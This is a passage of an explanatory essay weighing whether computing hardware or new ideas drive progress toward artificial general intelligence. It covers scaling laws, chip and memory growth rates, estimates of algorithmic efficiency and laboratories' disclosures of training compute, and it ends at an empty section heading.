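# Hardware, ideas and artificial general intelligence: which advances faster, and what a change of architecture would take

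## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do the full range of cognitive work that people do. Writers differ on how capable a system must be to qualify, and there is no agreed test. People have argued since the first electronic computers about what it would take to get from existing machines to such a system. A recurring answer is that memory and computing power grow quickly and fairly steadily, while understanding of deduction and decision-making grows slowly and unevenly. On this view, AGI has to wait for one or more "aha" moments, conceptual breakthroughs that nobody can schedule.

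The claim has two parts. The first is that hardware advances faster than concepts. The second is that no amount of hardware will produce AGI until somebody has the missing idea. One can accept the first and reject the second, because fast enough growth in hardware might make up for slow progress in ideas. A related claim about "hardware overhang", which builds on both parts, is that if the idea comes late, the computers already built could turn it into a sudden jump in capability.

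### An old disagreement

In 1950 Alan Turing guessed that a machine with about a billion binary digits of storage could pass for a person in written conversation. He expected engineers to supply the storage and thought the main problem was writing the program. John McCarthy (2007), one of the founders of AI research, held in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* that the computers of thirty years earlier were already fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He also reported that most researchers thought AI needed new fundamental ideas, which made it impossible to predict when it would arrive.

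The opposite view is about as well established. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that AI improves at the same pace as the computers available to researchers, and in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) he forecast cheap computers of brain-like power for the 2020s. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision and concluded that general methods that can use ever more computation, especially search and learning, had beaten methods that build in human knowledge.

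Both camps have used the same evidence. The chess machine Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining enormous numbers of positions. McCarthy held that if a program needs that much computation to match a person, its designers lack some mechanism the person has. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, attributed the success of computer chess to a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore. They largely agree about what happened but disagree about whether winning that way is a substitute for understanding.

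Moravec also disputed that a shortage of ideas explained AI's disappointing progress between 1960 and 1990. He argued that computers became far cheaper in those years, but AI researchers' budgets per machine shrank about as fast, so a typical AI program kept running at about one million instructions per second. If he is right, the slow progress is weak evidence about what the ideas of the time could have done with more hardware, because hardly anyone outside computer chess could test them on faster machines.

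Sutton thinks ideas matter, but he argues that the ones that last, such as search and learning, are few and general, and that they work better as computation gets cheaper.

### How a language model comes about

Most of the evidence since 2017 concerns large language models, so it helps to know how developers make one. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic containing a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. Training means finding good values for them. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, sets out the procedure for a language model, which goes roughly like this:

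1. Give every weight a random starting value.
2. Feed the network a stretch of text and have it assign a probability to every possible next token (a token is a word or a piece of one).
3. Compute the loss, a number that is large when the network gave a low probability to the token that actually came next.
4. Work backwards through the arithmetic to find which way to nudge each weight so that the loss falls, and nudge it. Then repeat with more text, up to trillions of tokens.

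Nothing in these steps mentions grammar, facts or logic. Whatever the network picks up of them, it picks up because they help with prediction.

Most large language models use a network design called the transformer, which was introduced in 2017. It represents each token as a list of numbers. In each layer, an operation called attention compares a token's list with those of the tokens before it, scores how relevant each one is, and mixes in information from them in proportion to the scores. In "the keys to the cabinet are", attention lets the network use "keys" when it predicts the verb, although "cabinet" is nearer. Further arithmetic then transforms each list separately, and the next layer repeats these steps on the result. The older LSTM (long short-term memory) network processed text one token at a time and stored information about all the earlier text in a memory of fixed size. A transformer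 can process all the tokens of a training passage at once, which suits chips that do many operations in parallel.

Pretraining is next-token training on a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning usually comes later: the model attempts a problem, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program shifts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Microsoft AI (2026) built MAI-Thinking-1 in these two stages, with many thousands of steps in the second. The result is a reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before it answers. Turing had already pointed out that a pupil taught only by rewards and punishments receives no more information than the number of them given, so most of the teaching has to come through some richer channel. In current practice that channel is pretraining.

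Researchers disagree about how much credit each stage deserves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from pretraining. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) therefore proposes that the industry use pretraining loss as a shared measure.

### Compute, loss and scaling laws

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, and training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) treats training compute as proportional to the number of parameters active at each step times the number of steps. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter per token, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 x 10^24 FLOP. Inference compute is the arithmetic a finished model uses when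 people run it. R and D compute is what a laboratory uses for experiments, as distinct from final training runs and serving customers.

Pretraining loss is a model's average surprisal over a text, and lower is better. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its surprisal at that token is −log2(p) bits, so a probability of one half gives 1 bit and one eighth gives 3 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss, which is why researchers also call the loss log-perplexity. A loss of 3 bits corresponds to a perplexity of 2^3 = 8, the same uncertainty as choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Pachocki's post gives the loss for 13 OpenAI models. Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that all 13 were scored on one fixed set of text from OpenAI's own codebase, which the company had held out for the purpose.

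Two objections to this yardstick appear in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's AI blog. Scores from different model families are hard to compare, because developers cut text into tokens differently and train on different data. And the measure misses everything after pretraining. On OpenAI's own numbers GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and Mowshowitz credits nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between to later training and the move to reasoning models. (The held-out sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.)

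A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its data and its training compute. In terms of compute C alone the usual form is

L(C) = E + a·C^(−α)

where E is a floor that no model can get below, because text is never fully predictable, and a and α come from fitting the curve to actual training runs. If α were 0.05, every tenfold increase in compute would remove about 11 percent of the loss still above the floor. Progress of this kind is smooth and expensive. The formula predicts loss, though, and people care about abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment on the OpenAI figures, which Don't Worry About the Vase reproduces, was that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would turn up at which loss.

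### What counts as a conceptual advance

A good deal of the argument about breakthroughs is an argument about the word. It can refer to at least these:

- A more efficient version of a known method, such as a better rule for adjusting the weights. Changes like this are common and mostly small. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested a number of them on a small transformer and found that most saved less than half the compute.
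- A new architecture or training method, such as the transformer in place of the LSTM, or reinforcement learning on top of pretraining. When a new design replaces the field's main architecture or training method outright, the change is a paradigm shift.
- A theory of reasoning: an account of what sound deduction or a good decision consists in, explicit enough to program.

McCarthy spent his career on the theory of reasoning, trying to express common sense in mathematical logic, but he did not think AGI strictly required such a theory. In lecture slides, McCarthy (2004) denied that another 1,000-fold increase in computer speed, or bigger neural networks, would achieve human-level intelligence, but allowed that a learning or evolutionary system might reach human-level performance without anyone gaining the understanding he sought. Turing had similarly expected that the teachers of learning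 machines would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside them.

What the claim that AGI requires a breakthrough means depends on what counts as a breakthrough. If every efficiency gain counts, breakthroughs happen all the time and the claim is true but uninteresting. If only a theory of reasoning counts, the claim would be refuted by a trained system that reached AGI while its makers still had no such theory. The version most worth testing counts new architectures and training methods as breakthroughs, because evidence could then go against either side.

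### One unit for hardware and ideas

Chip makers can measure their progress in operations per second or bytes per dollar. The invention of attention has no such measure, so there is no common unit for testing the claim that hardware advances faster than concepts. The usual solution is to measure ideas in terms of compute too.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) introduced the measure for this, the compute-equivalent gain. The gain is C'/C, where C is a model's training compute before the improvement is added and C' is the estimated training compute the old method would have needed to match the improved model. Similarly, if an idea reduces the training compute needed for a fixed result from 10^25 to 2.5 x 10^24 FLOP, the gain is 4, and the idea was worth as much as four times the hardware. Running the old method at the larger scale is often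 too expensive, so researchers settle for a lower bound. If an improved model beats an unimproved one that had five times the training compute, the gain is at least 5.

Algorithmic progress is improvement from better methods or data at a given amount of compute. Expressed as a multiplier, it can be combined with hardware gains. Ten times the compute with methods four times as efficient gives forty times the "effective compute". *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) estimated that effective compute for the largest experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018, but could not determine whether hardware or algorithms had contributed more.

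The conversion also loses things, and some of them bear directly on the claim.

The gain from a new method can depend on scale. Suppose that with compute C, the loss above the floor is a·C^(−α) under the old method and b·C^(−β) under the new one. Equating the two losses gives a compute saving proportional to C^(1 − α/β), where C is the old method's compute. The gain is the same at every scale if the exponents are equal, and grows with scale if the new method's curve is steeper. If α/β were 0.8, a gain of 4 at one budget would become about 16 at a budget a thousand times larger. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* allows for ideas that do nothing, or even do harm, at ordinary scale but help greatly with more compute. It is not obvious whether to credit such a gain to the idea or to the hardware that made it possible.

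Gundlach and colleagues conclude that when gains from better algorithms depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline, so the same series of models can show exponential progress against one baseline and none against another. If a laboratory kept the same transformer recipe for years and only bought more chips, its algorithms would seem to improve every year when measured against an LSTM, even though they had not changed.

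Measured growth also depends on what is counted. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective training compute grew between 100,000 and a million times from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or closer to ten million times if improvements made after pretraining are included. Neither figure includes memory, the other half of "memory and computing power". This omission may matter little if the two grow together, as Moravec believed. Through most of computing history, machines had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, but whether that still holds needs to be measured.

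The most serious gap is that C' might not exist. People who think AGI needs a breakthrough are claiming that, for some abilities, no amount of compute would be enough under the present method. If they are right, the compute-equivalent gain from the missing idea is infinite or undefined. The measure works well for comparing speeds but is much less useful for judging whether AGI depends on a new idea, which needs other kinds of evidence.

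### What would count for and against

The claim about speed is easier to check. At a stated scale and against a stated baseline, it gains support if the computing power used for AI grows by a larger factor each year than the compute-equivalent gain from better methods, and loses support if methods keep pace. Another test is to run old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones.

For the claim that AGI waits on a breakthrough, these observations would count in favour:

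- More compute and steady refinement stop helping with some kind of cognitive work, and it stays out of reach until a new architecture or training method arrives.
- Most past progress traces back to a few inventions that could have come much earlier or much later than they did.
- People who know the field agree on what is missing, and systems without it keep failing where they said they would.

And these would count against it:

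- Abilities that experts had said would need a breakthrough turn up in larger and gradually improved versions of existing systems.
- New methods tend to appear soon after the hardware that makes them practical, so that ideas follow compute and seldom hold it up.
- A system meets some stated definition of AGI with methods already in use. That would settle the matter for that definition, and people with a higher bar could go on waiting.

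Some results are ambiguous. If would-be successors to the transformer keep failing to beat it, perhaps no successor is necessary, or perhaps nobody has thought of the right one yet. A sudden jump in capability is also hard to interpret, since either a new idea or a large purchase of chips can cause one.

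## Growth rates of computing power, memory and algorithmic efficiency

The computing power used to train notable AI models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The main estimates imply that developers need three to six times less training compute each year to get the same result, so algorithmic efficiency has improved at roughly the same rate as computing power has grown. Individual chips have improved much more slowly, by around 1.5-fold a year, and most of the growth in computing power comes from companies buying more of them.

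The claim that hardware advances faster than concepts therefore looks wrong if "hardware" means better chips. If it means all the computing power that developers can pay for, the two seem to advance at about the same rate, but the uncertainty about algorithms is wide enough that either could be advancing faster.

### Training compute

The 4.3-fold figure comes from a December 2026 chart by Our World in Data, a site that publishes long-run statistics. The chart uses a database that the research nonprofit Epoch AI maintains. It covers 1,102 models classed as "notable", for example because they set a new state of the art or had many users. The highest estimate of training compute is about 9.4 x 10^26 FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. At 4.3-fold a year, training compute doubles about every six months and grows about two-million-fold in a decade.

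About half of the notable models have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading models. The recent part of the trend therefore depends heavily on which companies disclose enough for outsiders to estimate their models' compute. All seven models at the top of the chart come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google.

Data centres have grown at a similar pace. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 launched in August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year. These data cover less than two years and only a few sites, so they are much weaker evidence of a steady trend than the training figures.

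### Better chips and more chips

Four things multiply together to give the compute of a training run:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of that speed in use × running time

Nvidia's main data-centre chips show roughly how fast chip design is improving. The V100 of 2017 could do about 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and the B200, announced in 2024, can do about 2,250 trillion, an 18-fold gain, or about 1.5-fold a year. Measured from the P100 of 2016, one generation earlier, the gain is 1.8-fold a year, because the V100 got a large one-time boost from new circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices.

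Some of the gain also comes from a bigger product. The B200 is two large chips in one package and draws about 1,000 watts, compared with 300 for the V100, so operations per watt rose only about fivefold. Cost is harder to estimate because Nvidia does not publish list prices. The V100 sold for roughly $10,000 new, and Nvidia's chief executive put the price of the B200's generation at $30,000 to $40,000. At those prices, a dollar bought about five times as much arithmetic after seven years, an improvement of 25 to 30 percent a year.

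If training compute grows 4.3-fold a year and better chips contribute a factor of 1.5, the remaining factor of about 2.9 has to come from more chips, longer runs and better use of each chip. Better chips then account for a little over a quarter of the growth on a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplied factors into sums.

Shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Broadcom makes with Google, show more directly how much growth comes from more chips and how much from better ones. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the number of chips Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 at about 800,000, up 65 percent on the quarter before. The computing power of those shipments doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s (the H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that analysts use as a unit). The average chip was therefore about 21 percent more powerful, and most of the growth came from shipping more chips.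 Broadcom was moving its customers to a stronger generation at the time, so better chips probably contributed more than usual that quarter.

Growth that depends on spending can run into limits unrelated to engineering. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025. As its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out, the leading laboratories can for a while expand faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it. But if those three companies took all of it, their computing power would grow only three- to fivefold, about one year's growth at the recent pace of training compute. After that they could grow only as fast as the industry produces chips, and capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion.

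Moravec blamed AI's slow progress before 1990 on shrinking budgets. Since 2010 the reverse has happened, and budgets have grown faster than chips have improved. Someone who expected steady hardware progress in, say, 1995 would have had in mind the improvement of 25 to 30 percent a year, or the somewhat faster pace of that time. The rest of the growth has come from investors' money.

### Why memory has lagged behind arithmetic

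Moravec's rule of thumb, one byte of memory for each instruction per second, no longer holds for AI chips. A B200 has 192 gigabytes of memory and can do about 12,000 16-bit operations per second for every byte. An arithmetic operation is not quite the same as an instruction, and the server around the chip has some ordinary memory too, but neither difference comes close to explaining a gap that large.

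Most of the gap between arithmetic speed and memory predates the current boom. Between the V100 and the B200, memory capacity grew 12-fold, from 16 to 192 gigabytes, and memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its memory, grew about ninefold, from 0.9 to 8 terabytes per second. Both grew about 1.4-fold a year, only slightly slower than arithmetic at the same precision. The difference is much larger if one counts the B200's 4-bit mode, which does about 9,000 trillion operations per second, 72 times the V100's best rate.

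Arithmetic is easier to speed up than memory for several reasons. The main memory on these chips stores each bit as charge in a capacitor, which is hard to shrink further because it has to hold enough charge for the circuit to read reliably. The faster memory inside the processor has also nearly stopped shrinking. Bandwidth is limited because arithmetic circuits fill the area of a chip, whereas most connections to outside memory leave through its edges. Chip makers now stack memory chips right beside the processor, which allows thousands of short wires, but the stacks are expensive and space along the edge is limited.

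Lower precision also helps arithmetic more than memory. The size of a circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length in digits, while the space needed to store them grows in proportion to their length. With half as many digits, up to four times as many multipliers can fit in the same area, but the same memory holds only twice as many numbers.

Chip designers have also had good reason to favour arithmetic. Multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about 2n^3 operations on only 3n^2 numbers (the two inputs and the result), so the chip can reuse each number many times after reading it once. Training allows this reuse because it processes a lot of text at a time.

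Running a finished model for a single user leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. To produce one token, the chip has to read every active weight from memory, and it uses each one for only about two operations. A model with 100 billion active parameters at one byte each has 100 gigabytes of weights to read. A B200 can do this about 80 times per second, so it can produce at most about 80 tokens per second, although its 8-bit arithmetic would be fast enough for more than 20,000. Companies close some of this gap by serving many users at once, so that each reading of the weights produces a token for every user. But each user's text also takes up memory, which limits how many users a chip can serve at once.

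Training also needs a lot of memory. A common training method keeps about 16 bytes for each parameter, because it stores running averages and a high-precision copy alongside the weight. Training a model with a trillion parameters this way takes about 16 terabytes, the memory of more than 80 B200s.

Buying more chips also adds memory. If computing power at the largest site grows 3.3-fold a year, while the chips there become 1.5 times faster and hold 1.4 times as much memory, the site's total memory grows about threefold a year. Memory and computing power therefore still grow quickly in whole data centres, as long as the spending continues.

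### Are hardware gains running out?

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist who works on running neural networks at low numerical precision, argued in the December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that the performance of graphics processors per unit of cost peaked around 2018. On Dettmers's account, later improvements came from features that chip makers can add only once, such as matrix circuits, high-bandwidth memory and 8-bit and then 4-bit arithmetic. A chip that already computes with 4 bits has very little precision left to cut. Under scaling laws, steady gains in performance require exponentially more compute, so if chips stopped improving, all of that growth would have to come from higher spending.

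Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at the cloud company Together AI, replied the same month, and the company's *Research POV* (2025) summarises the argument. Large training runs such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often achieve only about 20 percent of their chips' theoretical speed, and models serving customers often achieve less than 10 percent. Fu thinks that designing software and hardware together, and training in 4-bit arithmetic, could recover much of the lost speed. Fu also notes that the models people were then judging had been trained on older hardware, and that the results of training on clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest chips were not yet known.

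Fu's and Dettmers's positions can be reconciled. Raising chip utilization from 20 percent to 100 percent would be a fivefold gain. That equals about four years of chip improvement at 1.5-fold a year, or about 13 months of growth in training compute at 4.3-fold a year. No real program reaches 100 percent, so the actual gain would be smaller. It would still be valuable, but Fu's percentages don't show that chips themselves will keep getting better, which Dettmers doubts.

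The B200's gains make Dettmers's date of 2018 look too early, at least for arithmetic at fixed precision. But the drift towards bigger packages, more power and lower numerical precision fits the view that the easy gains are running out. The low figures for customer use are also partly due to the memory problem described above, which software can only partly work around.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

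Estimates of algorithmic progress mostly come from regression. Researchers collect many models with known performance, training compute and date, and estimate how much better the later ones perform than expected from their compute.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated how quickly algorithms improved between 2012 and 2023. They took published results on standard text datasets and fitted a scaling law in which each passing year had the same effect as giving the model more parameters and data. The pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold each year, according to a summary of the result in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The uncertainty range was roughly 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Ho and colleagues concluded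 that extra compute had contributed more than better algorithms to progress in that period.

That study covered only pretraining and ended before reasoning models appeared. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured progress by test scores. A single test is a poor measure because models go from failing nearly every question to answering nearly all of them within a year or two, so the researchers first combined many tests into one scale.

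1. Assume that each model has a single capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and that the model's score is σ(α(C − D)). Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Fit these numbers to all the data at once, in this case 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.
2. Relate capability to training compute F by C = k·ln F + b. The number k is what extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods.
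3. Estimate k from groups of models that differ in compute but share one training recipe. Three groups had enough data, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. The average was k = 0.168.
4. Work out b = C − k·ln F for every model and see how fast it rises among models at the frontier. It rose by 0.297 a year.
5. Convert that into compute. Two models of equal capability satisfy k·ln F1 + b1 = k·ln F2 + b2, so F1/F2 = exp((b2 − b1)/k). With these values, one year's progress is worth exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

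Epoch AI likens the scale in the first step to chess Elo ratings, which also allow comparisons between players who have never played each other. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, of which better algorithms contributed about 0.3, or slightly more than half.

The sixfold figure is a central estimate, with a range from no improvement to 50-fold a year. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about k, which is in the denominator of an exponent. The LLaMA 2 models give k = 0.20 and progress of about fourfold a year, while the LLaMA 3.1 models give k = 0.12 and about 20-fold. Ho and colleagues could not explain why LLaMA 3.1 gained so little from extra compute. They were suspicious of the result but had no strong reason to drop it.

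Other reasonable choices also change the estimate. Tracking the models with the best methods, whether or not they were the most capable overall, gives ninefold. Estimating k from all models together gives about threefold, but this estimate is biased downwards. Later models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the regression attributes some of the methods' effect to compute. The calculation also assumes that a better method saves the same fraction of compute at every scale, and the data were too sparse to check this.

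### Catching up with an existing capability

MIRI's post from December 2025 directly estimated how quickly the training compute needed to reproduce a capability falls after somebody first reaches it, using models from 2023 to 2025. The author set a series of capability thresholds on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each threshold, the author listed the first model to pass it and every later model that passed it with less training compute than any before, then fitted a line through them. The slope of the line is the yearly saving in training compute.

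The post's author weighted the thresholds by judgement and estimated about 60-fold a year. The median threshold gave 16-fold. The author expected about 20-fold for the year ahead, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 200-fold.

For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on most tests, with about a tenth of the training compute.

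Critics objected that a few inefficient models drive the estimate. Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 both had a reputation for using more compute to make up for weaker methods. If such a model is the first to pass a performance threshold, almost any successor will appear to show a large gain in algorithmic efficiency. Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared about a week after Grok 3 with similar scores and, by outside estimates, far less compute, but it is implausible that the field became ten times more efficient in that week. Ho and colleagues encountered the same problem when GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the compute. Naively extrapolated, that gain would be an improvement of 5^12, or more than 200-million-fold, a year.

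The objection was partly right. Removing Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 lowers the weighted figure from about 57-fold to 44-fold and leaves the median at 16-fold, so those two models alone do not explain the high result. But the estimates for individual thresholds range from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and with that much variation the method can establish little more than that catching up is faster than threefold a year.

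Catching up is also easier than leading, because a follower already knows that the goal is reachable and can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation). Reasoning models do some of their work when people run them, so a low training cost can come with a higher running cost. The pace at the frontier matters more for judging whether a shortage of ideas is delaying AGI, and the sixfold estimate is the better guide to that pace.

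### The rates side by side

The yearly factors in the first four rows come from comparing the V100 with the B200. In the last three rows, the yearly factor is the factor by which the training compute needed for the same result falls each year.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic per chip | 1.5x | 2017–2024 | 1.8x if the comparison starts in 2016 |
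| Memory capacity per chip | 1.4x | 2017–2024 | One pair of chips |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 1.4x | 2017–2024 | One pair of chips |
| Arithmetic per dollar of chip | 1.25x to 1.3x | 2017–2024 | Rough prices |
| Capacity of the largest data centre (Epoch AI) | 3.3x | Since August 2024 | Short period, few sites |
| Training compute of notable models (Our World in Data) | 4.3x | Since 2010 | No figure for about half the models |
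| Pretraining efficiency (Ho's 2024 study) | 3x | 2012–2023 | About 1.8x to 5.3x |
| Efficiency at the capability frontier (Ho and colleagues) | 6x | 2023–2025 | 1x to 50x |
| Catching up with an existing capability (MIRI) | 16x to 60x | 2023–2025 | 2x to 200x in its author's forecast |

The growth rates in the chip rows are all below every central estimate for algorithms and below the low end of Ho's 2024 range. The claim that hardware advances faster is therefore hard to defend if hardware means chips alone. Training compute's 4.3-fold growth is above the older estimate for algorithms, which is threefold, but below the newer one, which is sixfold. The newer estimate includes improvements made after pretraining, which the older one could not measure, so the difference between them does not prove that algorithmic progress sped up.

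### Anthropic's figures for training compute

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's pretraining losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The paper responds to OpenAI's proposal to use pretraining loss and discusses which measurements laboratories should use to slow down safely. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports Kaplan's view that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Training compute has therefore become a much poorer guide to capability than loss.

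Anthropic reported that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. The outside estimate for GPT-6 Astra is more than 9 × 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier in future without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP.

Anthropic has an interest in saying that leading models fall below 10^26 FLOP, the threshold that laws in California and New York use to define frontier models. Since June 2026 it has been asking for a threshold of 10^25, which is easier to justify if they do. It did not give figures for individual models, and "most" allows for the largest to be above 10^26. Still, Anthropic knows how much compute it used, and it has no obvious reason to understate the size of its models when it is about to be compared with its rivals.

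Outsiders had generally assumed a higher figure. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov revised an earlier guess about the Opus 4 models. That guess, which inferred the model's probable size from what Anthropic charges customers, was about 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens of training text for each. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, training such a model takes about 3 x 10^26 FLOP. The new guess is 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each, which gives about 7 x 10^25 FLOP, about a quarter as much. Nesov thinks the company's Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, could still have used more than 10^26.

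An error of that size matters for the regressions if it affects only the newest models, because outsiders then credit compute with gains that better methods produced. For example, if they overestimate compute fourfold at the end of a two-year period and not at all at the start, they overstate its annual growth by a factor of 2. Measured compute growth of 4.3-fold a year should then have been about 2.2-fold, and measured algorithmic progress of sixfold a year should have been 12-fold. Overestimating every model's compute by the same factor would not change the measured rate of algorithmic progress, which depends only on differences between models.

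Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the published data has this problem. But it is fairly clear that, for at least one leading developer, ideas have recently contributed more to progress, and training compute less, than outside estimates suggested.

According to 机器之心, Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because laboratories need enormous amounts of it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning. A training run that uses little compute may depend on a very large amount used in the work that made it efficient.

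### Why the trends cannot separate compute from ideas

Compute and methods have improved together, year after year, and that makes it difficult to say which of them was responsible for what. The regression shows the problem exactly. Suppose compute grows at a constant rate, so that ln F rises by g each year, and b rises by r. Then C = k·ln F + b rises each year by

k·g + r

and the record of capability over time reveals only this sum. Take the observed rise of 0.55 units a year and compute growth of 4.3-fold, which makes g about 1.46. If k is 0.25, algorithmic progress comes out at about twofold a year. If k is 0.168 it comes out at about sixfold, and if k is 0.10 at about 57-fold. All three fit the trend equally well, and between them they cover most of the published range.

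Ho and colleagues also tried the simplest regression, which estimates the effects of compute and time together from all models, and got an estimate of about 20-fold a year. They warned that compute and algorithmic progress are correlated, which makes the split between them hard to trust. Their main method avoids this problem by estimating k from models that share a recipe, but the result then depends on 12 models from one company, none of them newer than 2024.

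*My picture of the present in AI* gives an informed guess, not based on a regression, that algorithms account for perhaps 60 or 80 percent of overall progress, with more training compute and more spending on data supplying the rest. The lower figure is plausible. If training compute grows 4.3-fold a year, and data is left aside, a 60 percent share implies algorithmic progress of about ninefold a year. An 80 percent share would imply more than 300-fold, so it makes sense only if the training compute of leading models has been growing much more slowly than 4.3-fold a year. Anthropic's disclosure makes this easier to believe.

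There is a deeper difficulty, which better data on training runs would not remove. Finding good methods itself takes compute, because a laboratory has to run a great many experiments to find the few changes that help much. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&amp;D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R and D compute^0.45

With these assumed exponents, doubling the compute for experiments with the same researchers would speed up software progress by about 37 percent. The exact values don't affect the general point that some of the progress attributed to ideas in the regressions came from buying more chips for research, and would have been slower if hardware had not advanced. Methods that make compute more productive also give companies a reason to buy more of it.

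You also can't tell from a yearly rate how many ideas produced it. Sixfold progress in a year could come from dozens of small savings or from one invention and little else, and these would have very different implications for anyone waiting for a breakthrough. To tell which happened, researchers have to train models with one ingredient changed and the others held fixed.

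## Training experiments that separate ideas, data and scale

New models usually improve on both the architecture and the training text of earlier ones. Experiments that retrain a model with only one of these changed can separate their effects. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that developers increasingly choose training text to suit popular benchmarks.

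Researchers have to extrapolate from controlled experiments to frontier models, because nobody can afford to train a frontier model dozens of times. The experiments use models trained with between ten thousand and a trillion times less compute.

Gundlach and colleagues retrained small models with old and new components, and traced most of the efficiency gains since 2012 to two changes whose benefit grows with compute. An experiment from September 2026 trained old and new model designs on both old and new text. At the small scale tested, better text had contributed about three times as much as better design.

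### Removing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to account for the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that Ho's 2024 regression implies for 2012 to 2023. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component for an older version, retuned the learning rate (the size of each nudge to the weights) and trained it again. They measured each component's compute-equivalent gain at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all the altered models could reach. In natural logarithms, which they use, that loss is a perplexity of about 200, typical of a very weak model.

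| Change | Gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's main arithmetic instead of after it | 1.87x |
| The AdamW rule for adjusting weights instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67x to 1.87x |
| A newer way of encoding word order (rotary instead of sinusoidal) | 1.44x |
| A newer non-linear function inside each layer (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17x |
| A simpler rescaling formula | 1.09x |
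| A different schedule for the learning rate | Less than 1.05x |

Papers that introduce a method generally report larger gains from it than this, and larger gains than later papers report when they use it only as a baseline.

The gains also don't multiply. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with four components reverted at once. Multiplying the gains measured separately predicted that the modern version would be about 3.5 times as efficient, but the fitted curves gave 1.33. Comparing individual training runs gives 2.7, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might then run worse than a Model T because the parts are mismatched. Testing parts this way would therefore overrate the modern engine.

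The full change from an LSTM to the modern transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with a predicted 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues multiply this by estimates from other people's work: about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network processes each token, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The product is about 76, which leaves a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

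### Two curves with different slopes

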